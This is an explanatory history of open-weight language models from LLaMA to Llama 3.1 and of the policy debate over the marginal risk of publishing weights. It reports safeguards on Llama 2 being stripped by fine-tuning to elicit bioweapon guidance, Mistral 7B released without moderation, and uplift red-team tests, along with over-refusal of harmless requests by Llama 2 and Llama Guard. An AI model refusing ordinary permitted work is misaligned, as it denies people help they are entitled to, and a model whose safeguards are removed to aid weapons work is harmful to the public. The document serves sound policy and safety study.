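| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Nano only: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Undisclosed | Google's apps, API; Nano on phones | Technical report with model card |
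| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Limited preview, then apps and API | Technical report with model card |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic's app and API, Bedrock, Google Cloud | Model card, with ASL-2 rating |

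## 2023 and 2024: the downloadable models LLaMA, Mistral 7B and Mixtral

Meta described a family of language models in detail and offered the weights to researchers less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size. About a week after Meta's announcement, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. By the end of 2023, Meta and the new French company Mistral were publishing weights on purpose, and in July 2024 Meta published a model close in ability to the best closed ones.

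### LLaMA, built to be cheap to run

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), 82% of the text was filtered web pages, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Anyone could obtain this data, but one of the book collections, Books3, included pirated copies, and several authors sued Meta over copyright in July 2023.

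Touvron and colleagues designed LLaMA with the cost of running the model in mind. They objected that DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which had shown how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, ignored this cost. DeepMind recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion.

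The formula in the previous section gives 1.2 × 10²² training operations for the 10-billion-parameter model and 4.2 × 10²² for the 7-billion-parameter one, or 3.5 times as many. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so about 20 billion for the larger model and 14 billion for the smaller. If the two are equally good, the smaller one needs fewer operations overall, including training, after about 5 trillion tokens of use. That is a lot for one laboratory but little for a popular service. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026.

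This approach suits a downloadable model especially well, because the developer pays for the training once and every user, including those with bad intentions, needs less memory and computing power. LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests in the paper and ran on one V100 processor, while GPT-3 needed eleven to hold its weights.

Meta applied the idea mainly to the small models. LLaMA-7B was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, but LLaMA-65B was trained on only 21, close to DeepMind's recommendation. LLaMA-65B roughly matched Chinchilla and PaLM overall, although it trailed both by a few points on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues thought the MMLU gap might be because they had used only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while the developers of Chinchilla and PaLM had used up to 2 terabytes of books.

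### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta released LLaMA under a noncommercial research licence (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023) and decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have the weights. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread over BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

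CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Nellis (2023) reported for Reuters that Meta acknowledged some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy and said it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because ordinary people still had little access to the model while every malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

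People adapted LLaMA quickly. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a MacBook by storing each parameter in half a byte. Three days later, Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. This is a form of distillation, and it cost them less than $600. Stanford had obtained the weights legitimately through Meta's research programme, so some of this work would have happened without the leak. The AI company Together led a project to rebuild LLaMA's training dataset from the description in Meta's paper.

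On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked whom Meta had consulted, how it had decided on the release, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead.

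In their letter, the senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When a user asked for a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This difference is weak evidence about open models in general, because LLaMA was a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything, while ChatGPT was a finished product. The senators also gave little evidence of actual harm. They cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford taking Alpaca's public demonstration offline after it gave false and troubling answers.

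VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to open science. Others answered the senators more directly. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered the release an acceptable risk because LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models. He also thought the release had made little difference to how widely language models spread, since a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since published a better model. Vipul Ved Prakash, who headed Together and had built anti-spam systems, said spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages.

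### Llama 2, with safety training and a conditional licence

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a review of language models, reports that Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and could take in twice as much text at once as the first LLaMA.

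This time, Meta also published chat versions with built-in safeguards. It first fine-tuned them on examples of safe answers to risky requests. People then compared more than a million pairs of answers, and Meta used their choices to train two reward models, one to score answers for helpfulness and the other for safety. Meta kept them separate because the two aims can conflict, as when the most helpful answer to a question about poisons is also the most dangerous. In the last stage of training, Meta used the safety score if the request was known to be risky or the answer looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

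Meta also generated answers while instructing the model to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give similar answers without the instruction. More than 350 people red-teamed the models. Meta had trained a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, but held it back because it had not had enough time to red-team it. Developers have this control over an open-weight model only before they release it.

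However, Meta published the base versions of Llama 2 alongside the chat versions. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could fine-tune a base version to follow instructions, without having to undo any safety training.

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence had conditions that the usual definition of open source does not allow. An acceptable-use policy banned purposes such as crime, weapons development and deception. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Users also could not train other language models on Llama 2's output. The Open Source Initiative objected within days, because open-source licences may not discriminate against particular users or fields of activity.

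The 700-million rule protected Meta from a handful of very large rivals and had no obvious safety purpose. The acceptable-use policy addressed safety but, like other licence terms, was hard to enforce against someone running the model at home.

Tristan Harris and Zuckerberg disagreed about the danger of Llama 2 at a closed meeting of senators and technology executives on 13 September 2023. Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, said his team had removed the model's safeguards in a few hours for $800 and that it then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people who spoke to reporters for a Press Herald story. Both could be right. Refusal training may be quick to remove once the weights are public, but how much its removal matters depends on how much the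 model adds to a web search.

### Mistral 7B, without moderation

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta in 2023 to found Mistral with Arthur Mensch, a researcher from DeepMind. On 27 September they released their first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a BitTorrent link on social media. LLaMA had also spread through BitTorrent, but against Meta's wishes. Mistral released its model under the Apache 2.0 licence, with no acceptable-use policy and no limit on the size of the user's business.

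Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that the model beat Llama 2 13B on every test they ran, with about half the parameters. On reasoning and comprehension, it performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. On factual knowledge, it performed like one only 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model has less room to store facts. One design change let each layer look back only 4,096 tokens, although information from earlier text can still pass from layer to layer. For a text of 32,000 tokens, this cuts the memory needed to keep track of the text by a factor of eight.

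Mistral also released a chat version and said in its announcement that this version had no moderation mechanism. It described the model as a quick demonstration and invited others to help find ways to add safeguards. Paul Röttger, who researches the safety of language models, wrote that 20 minutes with it had shocked him, because so few new models answered malicious requests so readily. He supported open models but thought this was the wrong way to release one. Many developers liked that it refused so little, since Llama 2's chat models had a reputation for refusing harmless requests.

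In the paper, published two weeks later, Jiang and colleagues offered an optional safeguard, a short standing instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With it, the model declined all 175 harmful requests in their test set, and its score on a conversation test fell slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10. The model still explained how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2 13B refused that question when given Meta's own safety instruction and answered it without that instruction.

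The chat model could also filter other text. On a set of ordinary and hostile requests, 99.4% of those it classed as acceptable were acceptable, and it recognised 95.6% of all the acceptable ones. Like other optional safeguards, these tools could help a business that wanted a polite chatbot but did nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

### How Mixtral uses two experts out of eight

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December 2023, again by BitTorrent and under Apache 2.0. It is a mixture of experts built on the design of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block, which lets each token draw on information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. Mixtral keeps the attention blocks but has eight feed-forward blocks in every layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses between them.

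Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe what happens when a token reaches a layer:

1. The token arrives at the router as a list of 4,096 numbers, x, which represents it in its context.
2. The router multiplies x by a table of learned numbers to get eight scores, one for each expert.
3. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into proportions that add up to 1.
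4. The two chosen experts each process x, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions.

If the router chooses experts i and j, with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the output y is:

y = gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) + gⱼ × Eⱼ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) and gⱼ = 1 − gᵢ

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose experts 3 and 7 have the highest scores, 2 and 1. The proportions are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 73% of expert 3's output plus 27% of expert 7's. The layer doesn't run the other six experts for that token. Each of the 32 layers has its own router and eight experts, so this selection happens 32 times for each token.

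The name "8x7B" suggests eight models of 7 billion parameters, or 56 billion in total. But the experts are only the feed-forward blocks, and everything else exists once. Each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, about 176 million parameters. One expert in each of the 32 layers makes 5.64 billion. The parts that all tokens share, mostly the attention blocks and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, add about 1.6 billion. The totals follow:

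all parameters = 8 × 5.64 billion + 1.6 billion = 46.7 billion

active parameters per token = 2 × 5.64 billion + 1.6 billion = 12.9 billion

Multiplying 7 billion by 8 overstates the number of parameters in Mixtral 8x7B because it counts the shared parts eight times. The computation needed to run the model depends mostly on the number of active parameters, and the memory needed depends on the total.

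| Model | All parameters | Active per token | Memory at two bytes | Operations per token | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 14 GB | 14 billion | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 13 billion | 26 GB | 26 billion | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 93 GB | 26 billion | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 billion | 69.9% |

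Mixtral needs about as much computing per token as Llama 2 13B but does slightly better on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which needs five times as much. Its lead over the 70B model is larger in programming, where it solved 40.2% of the problems in one test compared with 29.3%, and in competition mathematics, where it solved 28.4% compared with 13.8%. The saving in memory is much smaller. Even at half a byte per parameter, Mixtral takes up 23 GB, which almost fills the best gaming card of the time and leaves little memory for the conversation itself. Jiang and colleagues add that choosing experts and loading their weights takes some extra time, so the real gain in speed is less than fivefold.

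Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialized in a subject, such as biology or law, and found none. The routers distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, among the experts in much the same way. Routing depended more on the form of the text. For instance, the routers often sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts. A developer therefore probably could not make a model like Mixtral safer by deleting a "biology expert" before publishing the weights.

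In December 2023, Mixtral's chat version scored 1,121 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. That put it just above GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 1,117, and well below GPT-4 Turbo, at 1,243. Anyone could now download a model about as good as the one behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the licence let them do almost anything with it.

Mistral kept the weights of some models private, including Mistral Medium and Mistral Large. From December 2023, it offered Medium, which was stronger than its downloadable models, only through its API. Large, its first flagship, launched in February 2024, and customers could use it through Mistral's own service or Microsoft's cloud. Mistral thus used its downloadable models to attract developers and its closed ones to earn money.

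Keeping the weights private did not fully protect them. In January 2024 a model called miqu, similar in quality to Mistral Medium, appeared on Hugging Face. Mensch confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built this older model by further training Llama 2 and had given the customer a compressed copy. As with LLaMA, the leak came from sharing weights with a limited group, a risk that an API avoids.

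### Llama 3.1 405B and the case for publishing it

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. On 23 July it published Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the 405-billion model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. It also went much further than it had with the original LLaMA in training small models on large amounts of data. It trained the 8-billion model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

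Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3% on MMLU, above the 85.1% of a GPT-4 version from January 2024 but below GPT-4o at 89.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. Cloutier and colleagues later ran four tests from that period and gave each model a combined score. Llama 2 70B got 39.9, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, Llama 3.1 405B 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. Llama 2 was much further behind GPT-3.5 on this measure than on MMLU, where their scores were nearly equal, because the four tests also covered programming and arithmetic.

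Zuckerberg gave his reasons for publishing such a model in an essay that day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that developers want to control their models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta could afford to give its model away because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money by selling access to models. It also wanted to avoid building its products on a competitor's platform, as it had to do on Apple's phones. The new licence kept the 700-million rule but let people use Llama's output to train other models, if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

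On safety, Zuckerberg argued that more people can examine an open model, and that governments and large companies with more computing power can use good models to counter individuals who misuse them. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

The argument about theft is weaker than it looks, because publishing a model makes it available to far more people than stealing it does. Greater computing power gives defenders an advantage against spam or hacking, since they can scan messages and repair software at scale. It would help much less against a biological attack, where a small group could do great damage before anyone responded.

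### The uplift tests

Zuckerberg had replied to Harris that Llama gave attackers nothing they could not find online. Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta tested a version of that claim by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model and the internet than with the internet alone.

To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta recruited teams of two. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. The control teams could use only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3, with tools for searching the web, running calculations and consulting hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded.

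Experts scored the plans at each of the four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts compare their judgments over several rounds to reduce individual bias. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or when it broke the results down by model size (70 or 405 billion parameters) or type of scenario (chemical or biological). It concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks.

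Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, volunteered for two hacking exercises. They used only the internet in the first, and both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in the second, which was a different challenge of similar difficulty. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced group improved significantly. Because everyone used Llama in the second exercise, practice could have made the model look more useful than it was, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing. But if the second challenge was harder, the added difficulty could have hidden a real benefit.

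Meta also let the models attack a deliberately vulnerable computer on their own. In 20 attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 with the 405-billion-parameter one, they found open connections and some weaknesses but never broke in. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's report on the hacking tests, nevertheless recommended that companies hosting Llama 3 run it with Llama Guard 3, a filter released with the model. In English, the filter cut harmful answers by 86% but roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

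The uplift tests were more informative than anything Meta had published about the first LLaMA, and they addressed marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. Meta checked in advance that the weapons study was large enough for its statistics, but the published account omits the number of teams, their scores and the smallest effect the study could have detected. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean no benefit, or a moderate one that the study was too small to confirm. The study also tested written plans rather than laboratory work, where a model might help more by correcting mistakes, or less because practical skills are hard to put into words.

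Meta tested Llama 3 with search tools and papers, but it did not report worst-case testing, which would have used a copy deliberately fine-tuned for making weapons or hacking. This is the most important gap for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power could create such a copy once Meta published the weights. The study could not measure what attackers would get from Llama 3.1 after months of modification.

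## 2023 and 2024: how to judge the added risk of releasing weights

Meta judged the added risk of Llama 3.1 by comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Researchers had argued over the previous year about whether that is the right comparison and how much evidence a developer needs before releasing weights it cannot take back. Two papers, each by more than 20 people, did the most to set out the positions.

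### The case for holding some models back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were concerned about models likely to appear in the near future, some of which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that if the risks of such a model outweighed the benefits, its developer should keep the weights private, at least until society had better defences. They did not say that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, and they thought open release had so far done more good than harm.

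Much of their argument depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more, because attackers would probably have found many of the flaws anyway, programmers can usually repair a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair.

Seger and colleagues expected patches to work less well for AI than for ordinary software. Developers understand little of how a model works inside, so they may not find the cause of a fault, and their repairs are often partial. Users also have less reason to install a safety patch than an ordinary software patch, which generally makes the program better for them. A safety patch often removes an ability, and people who want that ability will keep the old version.

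They also doubted that cost would keep attackers out. By their estimate, Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, but anyone could rent the processors to run it for about $4 an hour. Some attacks might need only a few good answers from a model, such as one that identifies a serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about the balance tentative because it depends on the model and on defences people might still invent. They gave reasons to expect harm but did not measure it.

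### Alternatives to full release

According to Seger and colleagues, developers could get some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by offering progressively larger versions of a model through an API and watching how people use each. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages by size, but it let people download every version. Keeping the versions behind an API also helps the developer judge the risk of publishing the weights. If it has to add many protections between stages, publishing the weights would probably lead to misuse, because users could then remove those protections. However, this approach delays useful applications, and competitors may take the customers.

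A developer can also let approved researchers download the weights, though the LLaMA leak shows how that can fail. A research API would be a safer way to let vetted outsiders fine-tune and examine a hosted model more freely than ordinary customers can. Seger and colleagues also recommended outside audits and rewards for members of the public who report safety failures. In an early trial of such rewards, OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT but learned of few problems its own testers had missed.

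Most of these arrangements let the company choose its own auditors, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted governments to enforce risk assessments when the stakes are high, including assessments of versions fine-tuned for misuse. They acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that developers cannot recall published weights or monitor their use. This means a harm would be hard to stop, but it doesn't show that open models make the harm more likely. The group included many academics, as well as people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all favour openness.

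They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. A full analysis of one kind of misuse has six steps:

1. **Threat:** say what the misuse is, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. **Existing risk:** establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** describe what already prevents it, such as spam filters or laws.
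4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. **Ease of defence:** consider how defenders could respond, including by using AI themselves.
6. **Uncertainty:** state the assumptions and what would change the conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored how fully it covered each step.

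| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spear-phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
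| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Intimate images made without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. The only complete study, on child sexual abuse images, measured how common computer-generated images were on forums where people shared such material, and gave evidence that most came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights.

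When Kapoor and colleagues scored Seger and colleagues' paper on its treatment of cyberattacks, they objected that it gave no evidence of open models contributing to attacks and did not compare open models with closed ones whose safeguards users had bypassed. This is a fair description, but Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about models that did not exist yet, so there could be no record of incidents involving them.

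Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. A gap in the evidence does not show that the risk is low either, and a table with one study per threat does not cover everything known.

In their own analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because open image generators let people without technical skill make pictures of a specific person, and many run on a phone or laptop. Since nobody could withdraw those generators, the researchers recommended acting against the sharing of versions tailored for this purpose and of the images themselves.

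### The steps applied to phishing

Spear-phishing is fraud that uses messages written for a particular person, such as a fake request from the victim's boss. Julian Hazell, one of Seger's co-authors, reported in 2023 that language models could write convincing emails of this kind at negligible cost. This finding is only a small part of what an argument against publishing weights would need.

Hazell clearly described how criminals with little skill could plan a phishing campaign and leave the writing to a model. He gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate the total harm they caused, so readers could not tell whether language models would increase that harm slightly or double it. He also said little about how well existing defences work, though email services and operating systems already catch many phishing messages, whether a person or a program wrote them.

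To show marginal risk, a researcher would need evidence that emails from an open model get past those defences more often, or deceive more people, than emails that criminals write themselves or obtain from a closed model. Hazell did not have this evidence. He discussed using AI to detect phishing, but not whether existing protections needed strengthening. He also did not examine his assumptions. For instance, if messages were already cheap to write, making them cheaper may not lead to much more fraud.

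With companies' consent, researchers could gather some of the missing evidence by sending staff harmless test emails, some written by people and others by open or closed models. They would count how many of each kind passed the filters and how many recipients clicked. This would measure one step well, but the result would soon be out of date as models and filters changed.

### NTIA decides to monitor

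In October 2023, President Biden ordered a government report on models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which received 332 public comments. In the resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency adopted the idea of marginal risk and counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

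- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- Future releases would add it to the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition reflects what a government can still change, since a restriction works best on models that nobody has published yet.

NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, but thought the most significant part in the near term might be help with phishing and other deception. This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view that nobody had yet demonstrated the added risk.

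The agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, and evaluate it against agreed indicators. It also recommended that the government be ready to limit access if the risks grew. One indicator was how long open models take to match closed ones. If they take months or years, dangerous abilities in a closed model give some warning of what people will later be able to download.

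NTIA recognised a weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify keeping a model's weights private may arrive after the weights are public. Monitoring also depends on continued political support, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

### Which baseline?

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning what the new model is compared with. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 2% of the time when the attacker has web search, 3% with existing open models and 3.4% with a new one. The new model then adds 1.4 percentage points of risk if the baseline is web search, but only 0.4 if it is existing open models.

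added risk = success rate with the new model − success rate at the baseline

The new model adds 140 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts (1.4 percentage points) compared with web search, and 40 (0.4 points) compared with existing open models. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to release the weights has a reason to prefer the smaller one.

Now suppose that four more releases follow, each adding another 0.4 points.

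| Model (invented figures) | Success rate | Added to previous models | Added to web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing open models | 3.0% | | 1.0 points |
| First new release | 3.4% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Third | 4.2% | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Fourth | 4.6% | 0.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Fifth | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |

A developer that refuses to add more than half a point would approve all five if it compared each with its predecessor. Attacks would then succeed two and a half times as often as with web search. If the developer instead compared each with web search, it would reject even the first.

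The main objection to marginal risk is that each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns. The paper found that companies' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and recommended that companies specify it. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, called this baseline a moving target that the company had set without external oversight.

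The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless.

One argument for the newer baseline is that it measures what the decision changes. If attackers already have a model that gives them a 3% success rate, withholding another that does no better protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed historical baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But it acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" and considers the choice of baseline an open question.

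The defence works well for a model that adds no risk, but less well for one that adds a little, especially if other developers then use that model as their baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how standards could slip gradually in this way, or suddenly if one company lowers its protections and many others follow. NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another.

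Developers could largely meet the objection by reporting both figures and setting a limit on the cumulative one. They would have to remeasure the old baseline periodically, because better defences can also make attacks that use web search less successful. A developer choosing between publishing a model and hosting it also needs a third comparison, with the same model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this requires testing how well the API's safeguards work instead of assuming they do.

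Success rates also leave out the number of attempts. Suppose the first new release is so cheap and convenient that attempts double from 10,000 to 20,000. Successful attacks would rise from 300 to 680, and most of the increase would come from the extra attempts rather than the better success rate. GovAI similarly argues that accidents such as bad medical advice are likely to become more common as a model gains users, even if its competitors are no safer.

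### Power and public scrutiny

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps cannot settle whether to publish a model, because the steps leave out the benefits of release and the harms of withholding it. Withholding models could give a few companies too much power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may output, and this matters more as people come to rely on such models for information. Others can set different rules for a model if its weights are open.

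Open weights also make it cheaper to compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at cloud rental prices, an expense that companies building on the models avoided. They conceded that publishing weights does little to reduce concentration in the AI chip market.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, takes the argument further. It warns that if the best models are always closed, the result could be "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on technology they can only rent. It cites more than 140,000 shared variants of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models as evidence that people want to adapt models themselves. These figures show a lot of activity, but not how many of the variants are useful.

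Seger and colleagues shared the concern about power but thought open release was a limited remedy. They separated four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people develop it, letting more people use it, sharing the profits and giving the public a say in how to govern it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with governance. Even in development, it doesn't give outsiders the money to train the next leading model. The company that publishes the weights may even gain influence, because it can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

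They suggested giving the public more control through citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards and regulation. These measures could influence a company's decisions without giving attackers the weights. But they work only while a company or government is willing to share power, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer decides.

The value of public scrutiny depends on what researchers want to study. Seger and colleagues noted that an API is often enough for testing how a model behaves. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but in 2023 they thought the methods were too immature to apply to the largest models, so publishing those models' weights would not yet help much. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an API can hinder even simpler work, because a hosted model's safeguards can block legitimate research, such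 as simulating online behavior that includes abuse.

A research API could solve this problem if the company relaxed the safeguards for approved users. But the company could still steer the research by deciding what to permit. Seger and colleagues therefore proposed that an independent body decide on access, as the Stanford-led report had in 2021.

Both camps accept testing by outsiders before release. The commentary in AI Frontiers suggests requiring it if necessary, along with a written justification for publishing. The camps disagree about what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. The commentary would permit release unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Özcan and colleagues would require credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and say that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Their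 rule avoids an irreversible decision, because a developer who withholds weights can still publish them later. It does harm if the developer never publishes them and customers grow dependent on a few suppliers in the meantime.

### The framework in 2026

Recent papers still use a baseline for comparison but focus more on what people could do with a model after modifying it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) expands threat identification into a way of profiling potential attackers before release, when a developer can still act on the findings.

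In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, published a more complete version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process from training to release. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A developer cannot assess these groups separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with ordinary users who could not have removed them themselves.

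Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by the most dangerous abilities a well-resourced group could draw out of it. They then weigh those abilities, the likely users and the conditions of use against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A model could be too dangerous to release one year but acceptable later if defences improve faster than attackers learn to use it.

Under their framework, developers publish green-zone models in full, restrict yellow-zone models (for example, by releasing them in stages or only to vetted researchers), and suspend the release of red-zone models. To address the problem of small steps, they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, as Kapoor and colleagues complained in 2024.

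Tse and colleagues would base the testing of open-weight models partly on how they compare with the best closed models: the most intensive testing for those that surpass them, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well behind. This saves effort on harmless models, but the baseline again moves, so a model with the same abilities would need less testing once the closed models had improved. In 2023, Seger and colleagues had avoided the term "frontier models" because a model can fall behind the best and still be able to cause extreme harm.

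## 2023 to 2026: how well safeguards hold once weights are public

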